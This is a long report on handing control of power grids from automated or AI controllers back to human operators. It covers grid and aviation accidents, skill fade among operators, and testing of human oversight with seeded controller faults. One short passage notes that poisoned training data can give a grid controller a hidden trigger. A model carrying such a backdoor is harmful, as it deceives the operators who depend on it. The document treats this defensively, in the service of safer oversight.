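A warning that the alarm system had failed would have helped most. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that such a warning was possible but that FirstEnergy's system lacked one. It would have to test the whole chain from event to alarm, because when computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, their diagnostics showed every program running while the alarms were still frozen. A better test would send a harmless event through the system every minute and sound a separate buzzer if no alarm resulted.

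An earlier warning might not have saved all the lines, because trees had grown into their path. But it would have reduced the amount of consumption the operators needed to cut. Simulations suggest that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line in service. Just before that line disconnected, they would have needed to cut 1,500 megawatts. The operators would still have had to act quickly, with no simulator training for emergencies and few switches for cutting off customers remotely.

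*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do. The two accounts are compatible, since running a grid with an unmonitored alarm system is also a decision.

### Air France 447: a handover without a reason

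On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The automation signalled that it was disengaging but gave the pilots little help in understanding why, or what else had changed.

The captain had left to rest, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, while ice crystals were blocking the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. The automatic thrust also disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

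The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft began to climb and lose speed. The other pilot said they had lost the speed readings, read out some of the failure messages, and asked several times for a descent. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain came back, almost a minute after the warning began, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

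The pilots could see a changing list of messages about the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none showed the cause, which was unreliable airspeed. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to steer, disappeared and then came back, at times pointing upwards. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

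It is less clear what the pilots believed. Neither mentioned a stall. Some of the flying pilot's actions, such as reducing thrust and trying to extend the speedbrakes, fit a fear of going too fast. He may also have thought the aircraft could not stall, as is true in its normal mode.

The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

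The most useful change would probably have been a message stating that the airspeed was unreliable. The computers had already detected inconsistent speed readings, and both co-pilots had practised a procedure for this fault in a simulator within the previous six months. That exercise had not included a rapid series of messages, and the co-pilots never connected it with what they saw. Keeping the flight director off until the crew switched it back on, and sounding the stall warning throughout the stall, would have removed two false cues. The pilots also lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude, which none of these changes would have given them.

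### Why watching makes people slower to take over

The co-pilots had been supervising an autopilot in steady flight when they suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment on this kind of takeover. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that gives advice based on stored rules. The experiment used five levels of control, from fully manual to fully automatic, and at some point the expert system failed.

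Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under automation, participants still noticed the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. This loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still made part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires relating each fact to the goal, a step that someone watching a computer choose can skip. Similarly, an operator might know that a line is at 95% of its limit without realising that only a battery is keeping it there.

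Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, makes it harder to say which part of the work people should keep. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. Automating the execution of actions helped most while the automation worked, but it worsened recovery after a failure. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but barely improved performance.

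That is a warning for director-style control, in which the agents carry out all the actions. It also conflicts with the earlier evidence that automating the choice is what harms recovery. The tasks differed, and neither experiment used control-room operators, so these results can't settle the question for a company. The human factors standard in FAA's *Ch3 Automation* takes the cautious position that people cannot maintain awareness passively and need meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

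At handover, an operator who has been watching the system needs the readings and an explanation that covers some of the reasoning they would have done while working the controls.

### A handover for the overloaded line

Suppose a controller is using a battery to keep the north line at 190 megawatts, just under its limit of 200. Each megawatt from the battery takes one off the line. At 15:00 the battery supplies 10 megawatts, but demand is growing and the battery has to supply 1 megawatt more every minute. Its maximum is 50, which it will reach at 15:40. The line will then start to heat up, and it will reach its limit at 15:50. (These figures are invented.)

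Until 15:40 an ordinary display shows the line steady at 95% of its limit. This is the third cause of surprise, a problem hidden by compensation. An alarm that sounds when the battery reaches its maximum leaves the operator ten minutes to respond. That is too late to use a gas plant that takes 30 minutes to start, because the operator had to decide to start it by 15:20. A warning based on the trend could come at 15:10, in time to start the plant.

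The operator approves using the gas plant at 15:12, but at 15:25 it fails to start. The controller then tries to move a circuit in a substation, but the switch doesn't respond. At 15:28 the controller has no remedy left that it may use without permission, so it hands the problem over.

| Part of the handover | What reaches the operator |
|---|---|
| 1. Early warning | At 15:10: "Battery at maximum by 15:40. Gas plant must start by 15:20 to help." |
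| 2. Current state | At 15:28: line at 190 of 200 MW, battery at 38 of 50 MW and rising by 1 MW a minute |
| 3. What the controller has tried | Gas plant failed to start at 15:25, substation switch did not respond at 15:27 |
| 4. Time remaining | Line reaches its limit at 15:50. Factories can cut 20 MW if told by 15:40, and another substation can reroute power if told by 15:45 |
| 5. Who is in control | Operator accepts the switches and factories, controller keeps the battery |
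| 6. Safe state | No answer by 15:31: call the supervisor. No answer by 15:35: ask the factories to cut consumption |

The early warning should become stronger in stages. Woods and Sarter argue that simple threshold alarms often come too early or too late, and that a warning should show when the automation is struggling or nearing the limit of its authority. They also caution against alerts that sound too often or interrupt more serious work. In the drone simulation by Dulchinos and colleagues, the display showed how the risk had changed over the last four minutes, and pilots could type "why" to ask for reasons. A grid display could plot the battery's output in the same way, so the operator can see the trend without reading a message.

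A description of the current state comes next, because the operator may have been doing something else. It should start with what threatens the goal and leave the details for later. The Air France crew instead got a list of consequences and had to work out the cause from it.

The list of failed attempts keeps the operator from spending five minutes on a switch that doesn't work. It must also include the condition in which each attempt left the equipment. If the switch had moved halfway through its sequence before failing, the grid would no longer match the operator's diagram.

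The time remaining should appear as a separate decision deadline for each remedy. "22 minutes until overload" suggests there is plenty of time, but the factories' deadline is only 12 minutes away. People may also lose part of that time to startle. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, which surveyed 239 airline pilots about a recovery method they use in service, describes startle and surprise as responses that can temporarily impair performance. A company therefore shouldn't count on a good decision in the first few seconds.

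Confirming a handover prevents two people, or a person and a machine, from acting against each other. On the Air France flight, the second pilot announced that he was taking the controls, but the other pilot took them back almost immediately without saying so. In a control room, the automatic controller should keep its task until the operator accepts it, and the display should then show that the operator has taken over.

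The operator also shouldn't have to take over everything. Woods and Sarter criticise systems that offer only two choices, fully automatic or fully manual, because the person loses the machine's help just as the situation gets worse. If the battery stopped supplying power when the operator took over at 15:28, the handover itself would overload the line, raising its load from 190 to 228 megawatts, or 114% of its limit.

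The last part covers an operator who is ill, away from the desk or busy with another emergency. Simply stopping is rarely safe on a grid, so managers and operators have to agree on the fallback beforehand. Here the factories' cut would take effect by 15:45 and keep the line within its limit until 16:10, giving someone another 20 minutes to find a lasting fix. The factories would lose some production, perhaps unnecessarily, but restarting them is much easier than restoring power to a region.

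Practising this sequence matters as much as designing it. After 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff considered fully restarting their software but decided against it, partly because they would have had even fewer functions during the restart. Staff should weigh a choice like this in practice before they face it in an emergency.

### When the controller has learned its behaviour

A conventional autopilot's modes may be confusing, but pilots can study them, and they stay the same until someone changes the software. A controller trained by machine learning may have no list of modes to study. Its behaviour can also change when engineers retrain it, even if the screen looks the same.

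Operators' experience with a controller can mislead them after it is retrained. Suppose the old version always used the battery before moving any switches, and the retrained version often moves switches first. Even if the new version is better on average, an operator who sees a switch move will assume that the battery has run out, because that is what it meant with the old version.

A company can reduce this problem by replaying recent cases through the old and new versions before switching. If the versions act differently in 60 of 1,000 cases, engineers can sort the 60 into a few patterns, which a better average score wouldn't reveal, and go through them with the operators. The company should also avoid changing versions during a shift or just before a storm, show the version number on the display, and keep the old version ready.

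Conditions outside the training data are harder to prepare for, because there are no past cases to replay. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, an AI that has no adequate rules for a situation might do nothing, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or act erratically. Repetition may be the most deceptive, because the operator sees a familiar action and assumes that the AI has recognised a familiar problem.

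A simple check can compare each grid reading with its range in the training data and warn the operator when, for example, solar output is higher than in any training case. This check would miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings, which can also cause trouble. For example, two lines may each have been out of service many times during training, but never together. Checking combinations would catch such cases but would also flag many harmless ones, because a large grid is nearly always in a combination that is new in some respect.

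Tampering can defeat such checks. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an attacker who corrupts the training data can make a model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. The trigger might be an ordinary reading, so the safe state and the line's protection must not depend on the controller.

### Predicting when a grid agent will fail

Prediction could provide the early warning in the first step of the handover. One method simulates what would happen if the grid lost a vulnerable line and raises an alarm if the agent has no remedy. Another trains a second model on records of past failures to learn which conditions tended to precede them. A third estimates how uncertain the forecasts or the agent's decisions are.

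AI4REALNET is building tools of this kind. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, lists failure prediction and uncertainty prediction as alarm functions in the project's open-source software for grid operators. The partners planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026 and to publish releases until March 2027. The project's publications listed on CORDIS include a 2024 paper by Lehna and colleagues on detecting faults in agents that switch grid equipment.

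Bessa's presentation gives no accuracy figures or warning times, so the 2021 grid competition is still the more useful guide. Its winner warned roughly 10 to 60 minutes ahead in five of its eight failures. For the north line, a 10-minute warning would leave 5 minutes to choose a switching action that takes 5 minutes. A 35-minute warning would leave 5 minutes to decide whether to start the gas plant, which takes 30 minutes.

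Frequent checks make false alarms a serious problem. A predictor that runs every five minutes makes 288 predictions a day. If it wrongly predicts failure 5% of the time, it raises about 14 false alarms a day. Keeping them to one a week would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would probably miss more real failures or catch them later. A company could use a sensitive threshold for a quiet change on the display and a strict one for an alarm that interrupts the operator.

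Some failures may give no useful warning. Dulchinos and colleagues describe brittle failures, in which automation outside its design conditions works normally until it suddenly fails. Retraining the controller can also make a failure predictor unreliable, because the predictor was trained on the old controller's failures and the new one may fail in different places. Engineers therefore have to retest the predictor whenever they change the controller, including on cases where the old controller succeeded and the new one fails.

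## Keeping the skills needed when the controller fails

A good handover gives the operator a clear problem and some time to solve it. When the controller hands over the north line, the operator also needs three kinds of skill. Hand control means carrying out a remedy without the controller, such as sending switching commands in the right order. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong, for example that the line looks steady only because a battery is compensating. Network knowledge means knowing this particular grid, including which substation is awkward to switch and which gas plant tends to start late.

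A controller that does the work takes away practice in all three, but they probably don't fade at the same speed.

### Which skills fade first

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people perform after a period without practice. The loss in performance grew from almost nothing right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, enough to put an average performer below about 92% of newly trained people. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, and speed lasted better than accuracy.

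The psychologist Stephen Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike. Repetition makes them automatic, and they tend to last. Cognitive skills, he said, require a person to stop and think about the situation and past experience.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with full automation, then with some or all of it switched off, at an airport most of them had never used. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director's steering cues.

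Their hand control was mostly intact. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed the assigned speed on 7. With full automation the figures were 0 and 4, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment but failed to keep track of where they were and what came next.

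The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always noticed something was odd, but many didn't follow it up. When one altimeter lagged, the five pilots who didn't compare it with the others all strayed from their altitude. When blocked sensors made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 came close to a stall. Most lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Ice had blocked the same kind of sensor on Air France 447.

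About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time under full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does, and lose them if they don't.

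That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and there was no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they failed. People whose minds wander may also be worse at such tasks. Hand control can also decline without practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, and found that this had a significant effect on how well they flew by hand.

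Manual skills may also fade faster in a control room than in a cockpit. Steering an aircraft is a continuous task, whereas switching a substation is a fixed sequence of separate steps, more like a preflight check. Arthur and colleagues cite several older studies in which people forgot fixed sequences sooner than continuous tasks. A newer and larger analysis found a clear difference only for tasks scored on speed and accuracy together. Pilots' continued ability to steer by hand is therefore only weak evidence that grid operators will retain their switching skills.

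The loss of network knowledge has the least evidence behind it. Marot and colleagues fear this loss but did not measure it. The knowledge can also go out of date even if operators forget nothing. Marot and colleagues note that the energy transition now changes how the grid behaves even within a year, so familiar remedies may stop working. Operators discover this when they solve problems by hand, but may miss it if they only watch a controller solve them.

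There is little direct evidence from control rooms about any of these skills. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sorted 829 measurements of accuracy by type of task. Of these, 736 came from laboratory tasks, medicine and sport, and 66 from military and transport tasks. The other 27 covered all remaining kinds of work, including any from process control, nuclear plants or power grids. The nuclear simulator studies described earlier compared degrees of automation and did not vary how many months operators had gone without practice.

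### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known field evidence of skill fade with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the clinics did examinations with or without the AI depending on the date.

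The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

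*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence besides this study on what happens to doctors' unaided performance, and it notes that the comparison was not randomised. Different patients, the season or a trend over time could therefore have caused some of the drop. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as they would if those earlier results had been partly luck. Because nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, the study can't show whether they searched less carefully or had become worse at recognising what they saw.

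Even if AI did cause the drop, "skill fade" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they were hardly out of practice, and three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

A later Norwegian trial fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might disappear once doctors no longer have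 the AI. But their measure could have missed a decline in how often doctors found very small growths. The Polish doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before.

These results don't show how much skill control room operators would lose. Searching a video image is a different task from working out why a voltage is rising. The colonoscopy AI also only marked parts of the image, and the doctors did the rest. An autonomous controller would take over far more of the operator's work, so operators could lose more skill than the doctors did. But if the problem is mostly reduced attention, it might matter less for an operator who has just received an alarm.

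The Polish researchers could do their study because the clinics had records from before the AI was introduced. A grid company needs a similar baseline. Unless it tests its operators in manual control before it switches the controller on, it won't be able to measure how much skill they have lost.

### A crew that meets a real failure every 18 months

Suppose that four events a year require manual control of a grid, and that six crews share the shifts. Each crew then handles one event every 18 months on average. But if the events fall on crews at random, a crew has about a 14% chance of going three years without one, and it is more likely than not that at least one of the six will.

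*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives something to compare this with. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical action. Without use, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for measures that mix the two. Tatel's earlier analysis of largely the same research predicts the loss for particular intervals, in standard deviations:

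| Type of measure | 3 months without practice | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.65 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| Mixed | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

At 18 months, operators would have lost all of their gains in accuracy and about two-thirds of their gains in speed. Real events are therefore far too rare to maintain the skill on their own. Losing accuracy faster than speed is also a problem for a grid, because an operator who still switches quickly but opens the wrong line can do more harm than one who hesitates.

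If the company will accept a loss of about half a standard deviation in accuracy, its crews need to practise every three months. That means four simulator sessions a year for each crew, or 24 in all. With four operators per crew and four-hour sessions, this takes 96 hours of simulator time and 384 hours of staff time a year, roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Practising every six months would halve those hours, but crews would lose about half of their accuracy gains between sessions.

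The calculation so far treats manual control as one skill. If there are six kinds of emergency, such as an overloaded line, high voltage or a frozen alarm system, a crew would face each kind about once in nine years. If a session has time for three scenarios, each crew gets 12 a year. It could practise all six kinds every six months, or the two most dangerous kinds every three months and the other four once a year. The second plan makes more sense if a mistake in those two cases could black out a region before anyone could undo it.

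These intervals are a starting point, because the results behind the averages vary widely. Some evidence suggests that operators would retain skills better than the table indicates. Tatel found that people retained accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and that occasional practice slowed its loss. Experienced operators have also kept practising long after first getting a task right. Arthur and colleagues describe this overlearning as apparently the most important influence on how long a skill lasts. But the analysis left out tasks with no physical action, so it doesn't cover pure diagnosis, a skill that may fade faster.

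A company can adjust the practice interval using its own results, provided it scores each crew's first attempt, since a real emergency may not allow a second. People relearn a skill much faster than they first learn it, so a crew that struggles with its first scenario may handle the third one well. Tatel warns that averaging over several attempts hides the loss. If crews do well on the first scenario after three months, the company can try four months, and if they do badly, it should shorten the interval.

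### What each remedy costs

Simulator drills are the safest way to practise rare emergencies, but they don't always prepare people for them. In the cockpit experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. Those seven handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others. The Air France co-pilots had also practised the fault they faced, but they did not recognise it. Trainers should therefore vary the fault, start drills without saying what is wrong, and sometimes include misleading readings.

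Apart from staff time, the main burden of drills is keeping the simulated grid up to date, since operators who practise on last year's network learn the wrong details. Practising diagnosis may not require a full replica of the control room. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain diagnostic skills, so operators could work through a short case at a desk between full sessions.

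In scheduled manual operation, a crew runs part of the real grid without the controller for a few hours. This has a big advantage over a simulator, because the operators see how the network behaves today, including anything missing from the model. But to keep their skills, they have to make the decisions themselves. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues think that just following the director's commands probably doesn't keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Carrying out switching steps that an AI has listed would likewise teach an operator little about choosing them.

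Running the grid by hand for practice puts customers at risk. Suppose each crew does so for four hours every three months and makes five decisions an hour, for a total of 480 manual decisions a year across all crews. If operators get 2% of them wrong and the controller would have got 0.1% wrong, the practice adds about nine errors a year. This may be acceptable if the errors waste a little wind power, but not if one of them could start a cascade. The company should therefore practise in a lightly connected region with plenty of spare capacity, have a second operator check each command in the simulator first, and stop if the grid leaves its normal state. The controller should be ready to resume at any time. With these precautions, crews practise only in calm conditions, so manual running can't replace drills.

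Operators can practice during ordinary work if they are asked for their own plan before they see the AI controller's. Airline crews are similarly supposed to check the flight computer's choice of where to begin the descent with a rough calculation of their own. For an overloaded line, the operator might name the cause and a remedy, then compare them with the controller's. This exercises diagnosis and knowledge of the network, and the comparison shows the operator what they missed.

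The evidence that asking operators for their own plan before they see the controller's preserves skill is indirect. Budzyń and colleagues list techniques that force people to think first as possible remedies that researchers should still study. Five plans at three minutes each take 15 minutes of a shift, and a real emergency may not leave even three minutes. Operators may also start to enter the first plan that comes to mind. Asking for a plan on a few interesting cases a week, when there is time, is probably better than asking every time.

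AI could also help operators learn from their own decisions. Marot and colleagues want an assistant that makes operators more efficient while developing their skills, and they cite chess programs that help players improve. They suggest such software could give feedback and counter biases, such as relying too much on the first piece of information. After a quiet shift, it might show an operator that they had relieved the north line with the same circuit in 18 of the last 20 cases, then ask what they would do if that circuit were out for maintenance.

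This idea is promising but has little evidence to support it so far. To give useful feedback, the software would need detailed records of each operator's decisions and a good simulator in which to replay them. If managers used those records to rank staff, operators would have a reason to choose whatever looked good in the statistics, so a company should decide who can see the records before it starts collecting them. Prompts to reflect should come after an incident, because during one they would be another interruption.

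Changing operators' jobs goes further than adding exercises to them. If operators keep their skills only when their work engages them, as advocates of the director role hope, a company should give them real tasks that need those skills, such as planning maintenance, investigating incidents, writing simulator scenarios or revising the controller's limits. For example, an operator who decides when the east line can go out of service must know what depends on it. These tasks exercise diagnosis and network knowledge without putting the live grid at risk, but they don't give practice in manual control.

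Nobody has shown that jobs designed this way slow skill fade. The closest evidence is the link between mind-wandering and errors among the pilots, which may not be causal. Designing jobs this way is also the most expensive remedy. If 24 operators each spend a tenth of their time away from the control desk, the company needs two or three more operators, which is about ten times the staff time the drills take. Having operators do the extra work at the desk would be cheaper, but the work would compete with supervising the controller. The cost is easier to justify if someone has to do the planning and investigations anyway.

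Quarterly drills are the obvious starting point for most grid companies because they are inexpensive and cover emergencies too dangerous to practise live. Between drills, companies can ask operators to draw up their own plans. Running the network manually is worth the risk mainly where the network changes too quickly for the simulator to be kept up to date.

### Operators who never worked without the AI

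All of these remedies maintain skills that people already have. Every pilot in the 2014 experiment had received considerable training in flying by hand before relying on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. The same problem will arise in control rooms as the operators who remember manual work retire.

Evidence on people who learn with AI is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 examinations that each of six new endoscopists performed without AI. Three of them had trained with an AI that marked possible growths. These three found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from the AI's frequent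 alerts to search thoroughly.

Each group had only three doctors, so the difference may come from the individuals and not their training, however many patients they examined. The Norwegian trial found a less lasting benefit. Its seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the remaining improvement over the first phase almost vanished. The doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience by then, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from ordinary learning.

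In both studies, the trainees still did the examination themselves while the AI gave hints. A trainee who watches a controller reroute power gets no such practice. New operators should therefore start on a simulated grid without the controller, and keep practising after they first get things right. They can then work on the real grid with the AI in advice mode, making their own plan before they see its suggestions, and supervise the autonomous controller only after that. This may add months of training for work they will seldom do, and managers under pressure to fill shifts will be tempted to cut it.

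The company also needs people who can teach manual control. If 24 operators have careers of about 25 years, roughly one retires each year. Ten years after the controller arrives, about 10 of the 24 will never have run the grid without it, but enough veterans will remain to put two in every crew. After 20 years only about five veterans will be left, too few to put one in every crew. They should start turning the incidents they remember into simulator scenarios well before then, while colleagues can still ask them why they acted as they did.

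## Testing operators and controller together and judging them in service

A company needs to test what happens when the controller is wrong and an operator has a chance to stop it, in addition to drilling crews without the controller and benchmarking the controller alone. Suppose a controller makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. If operators catch nine, one gets through, but if they catch only two, eight get through. A test of the controller alone would give the same score in both cases.

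Asking operators whether they like the controller doesn't show how well they work with it either. The TenneT operators who tried GridOptions rated it well, but it never gave them bad advice during the evaluation. An operator can like a tool and still follow its bad advice, or dislike one that would have helped. Testers have to include controller errors in the trials to find out how operators handle them.

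### Choosing scenarios and seeding faults

Good test scenarios can come from the controller's history, which includes near misses, the busiest days and the conditions in which engineers found the controller weak. But most scenarios should be ordinary, since operators also need to leave correct actions alone. A few experienced operators should agree beforehand which remedies are acceptable in each scenario, because there is often more than one. Neither the people taking the test nor the controller's developers should see the scenarios in advance.

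Testers then add seeded faults, which are errors they place deliberately to see whether the operator notices and corrects them. For a controller that relieves overloaded lines, they might use these:

- a switching plan that relieves one line but would overload another after the next loss
- a plan that relies on a reading that stopped updating 20 minutes ago
- a plan that meets the operator's target by draining the battery the morning shift needs
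- a controller that has stopped acting while its screen looks normal

Every fault in a test should leave something for the operator to find, such as a conflicting reading on another screen or a call from a repair crew. If nothing in the control room could reveal the fault, a miss shows that an operator can't catch that kind of fault and that the company needs another safeguard against it. It is no evidence that the operator was inattentive.

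### Comparing operators, controller and both together

Testers run the scenarios with operators alone, the controller alone, and both together. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios contain a seeded fault. The controller alone gets 80 right, and operators alone get 85. Together they get 88, because the operators catch 12 of the 20 faults but wrongly override 4 of the controller's 80 correct plans.

The combination looks best in the test because the seeded faults make the controller seem much worse than it is. If the controller's real error rate is 1%, it makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. Operators who perform as they did in the test catch 6 of these, but they also override 5% of the 990 correct decisions, or about 50. The controller alone gets 990 right, and the combination gets only about 946. A company should take the catch rate and the false-override rate from the test and combine them in the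 benefit model with the controller's real error rate and the cost of each kind of mistake.

For the catch rate, a correction after the last time to decide counts as a miss. The test should also measure two things that the model leaves out:

- **Response time:** the time from the first visible sign of a fault to the right intervention. The slowest responses matter more than the average.
- **Recovery:** how long the grid takes to return to its normal state, and what customers lose in the meantime.

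Crews that catch the same share of bad plans can still differ in how well they recover from the ones they miss. Two crews may both approve a bad plan, but one notices five minutes later that a line is heating up and reverses the switching, while the other does not, and the region loses power.

No operator should face the same scenario twice, because people remember what fixed the problem. Testers can instead write matched versions that put the same problem in different parts of the grid, and vary whether operators work first with or without the controller.

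### How many faults a test needs

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If operators have the same chance of catching each fault, then:

chance of a perfect score = (true catch rate) ^ (number of faults)

Operators who catch 90% of faults on average have a 4% chance of catching all 30 in a 30-fault test, and operators who catch 95% have a 21% chance. Catching all 30 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true catch rate is above about 90%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 catches without a miss, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

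Allowing one miss raises the number of faults needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. Testers have to choose the number of faults and the permitted misses beforehand, because the confidence figure no longer holds if they keep adding faults after each miss until the result looks good. Allowing a miss makes the test longer but fairer. Operators who catch 99% of faults would fail the 59-fault test 45% of the time, but the 93-fault test, with one miss allowed, only 24% of the time.

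Many operators will fall far short of these figures. If they catch 18 of 30 faults, their true detection rate could be from about 41% to 77%, which may be too wide a range to decide whether the operators are worth having.

The calculation also counts each fault as separate evidence. Catching 59 versions of the same stale reading shows that operators can spot stale readings, but not that they would notice a drained battery. Proving a 95% catch rate for each of six kinds of fault would take 59 catches per kind, or 354 in all, without a miss. A company that can't run that many tests should concentrate on the errors that could black out a region. Likewise, if three operators face all 59 faults, the result is little evidence of how their 21 colleagues would perform.

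False overrides can be tested with fewer scenarios, because each scenario contains many correct actions. If operators override none of 299 correct actions, the company can be 95% confident that the false-override rate is below 1%.

### Why operators do better when they expect a test

Operators who know they are being tested look for planted faults. They are probably rested, uninterrupted by calls from maintenance crews, and suspicious of any plan that looks a little odd. Faults are also far more common in the test than in service, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. A high catch rate in an announced test is therefore best read as an upper limit on the catch rate in service. If operators miss a fault in the test, they are unlikely to catch it on a night shift after a month without errors.

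Testing with rare faults gives a more realistic result but takes much longer. A company with six crews that runs four sessions a year for each crew, with three scenarios a session, runs 72 scenarios a year. If every scenario included a fault, the company would reach the 59 fault scenarios the test needs within the year, but crews would soon expect a fault each time. If only every third scenario included one, there would be 24 a year, and the test would take about two and a half years.

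Managers can tell operators that seeded faults will appear during the year without telling them when. In approval mode, managers could also occasionally show operators a faulty plan during a shift, provided the system can't carry it out even if the operator consents. They should do this only while the grid is in its normal state and the operator isn't busy, and should reveal the fault as soon as the operator answers. Seeded alarms are a bad idea on a live grid, because an operator might dismiss a real alarm as another test.

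The company should use the results to judge how well operators and controller work together, not to rank individual operators. Operators who fear a bad mark for each missed fault can protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar, which raises both the catch rate and the false-override rate.

### Air traffic agents in the trainees' exam

The most realistic recent trials tested AI agents with an exam meant for people. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, developed Hawk and Falcon, the agents that British controllers criticised for over-controlling and for plans that were hard to interpret. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* how the project adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new controllers.

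The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the project withheld the exam exercises, as the college does with its trainees. In the exam, each agent controlled three half-hour simulations while an instructor graded its safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then read the instructors' reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A human trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

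| Agent and exam date | Areas judged satisfactory | Areas judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

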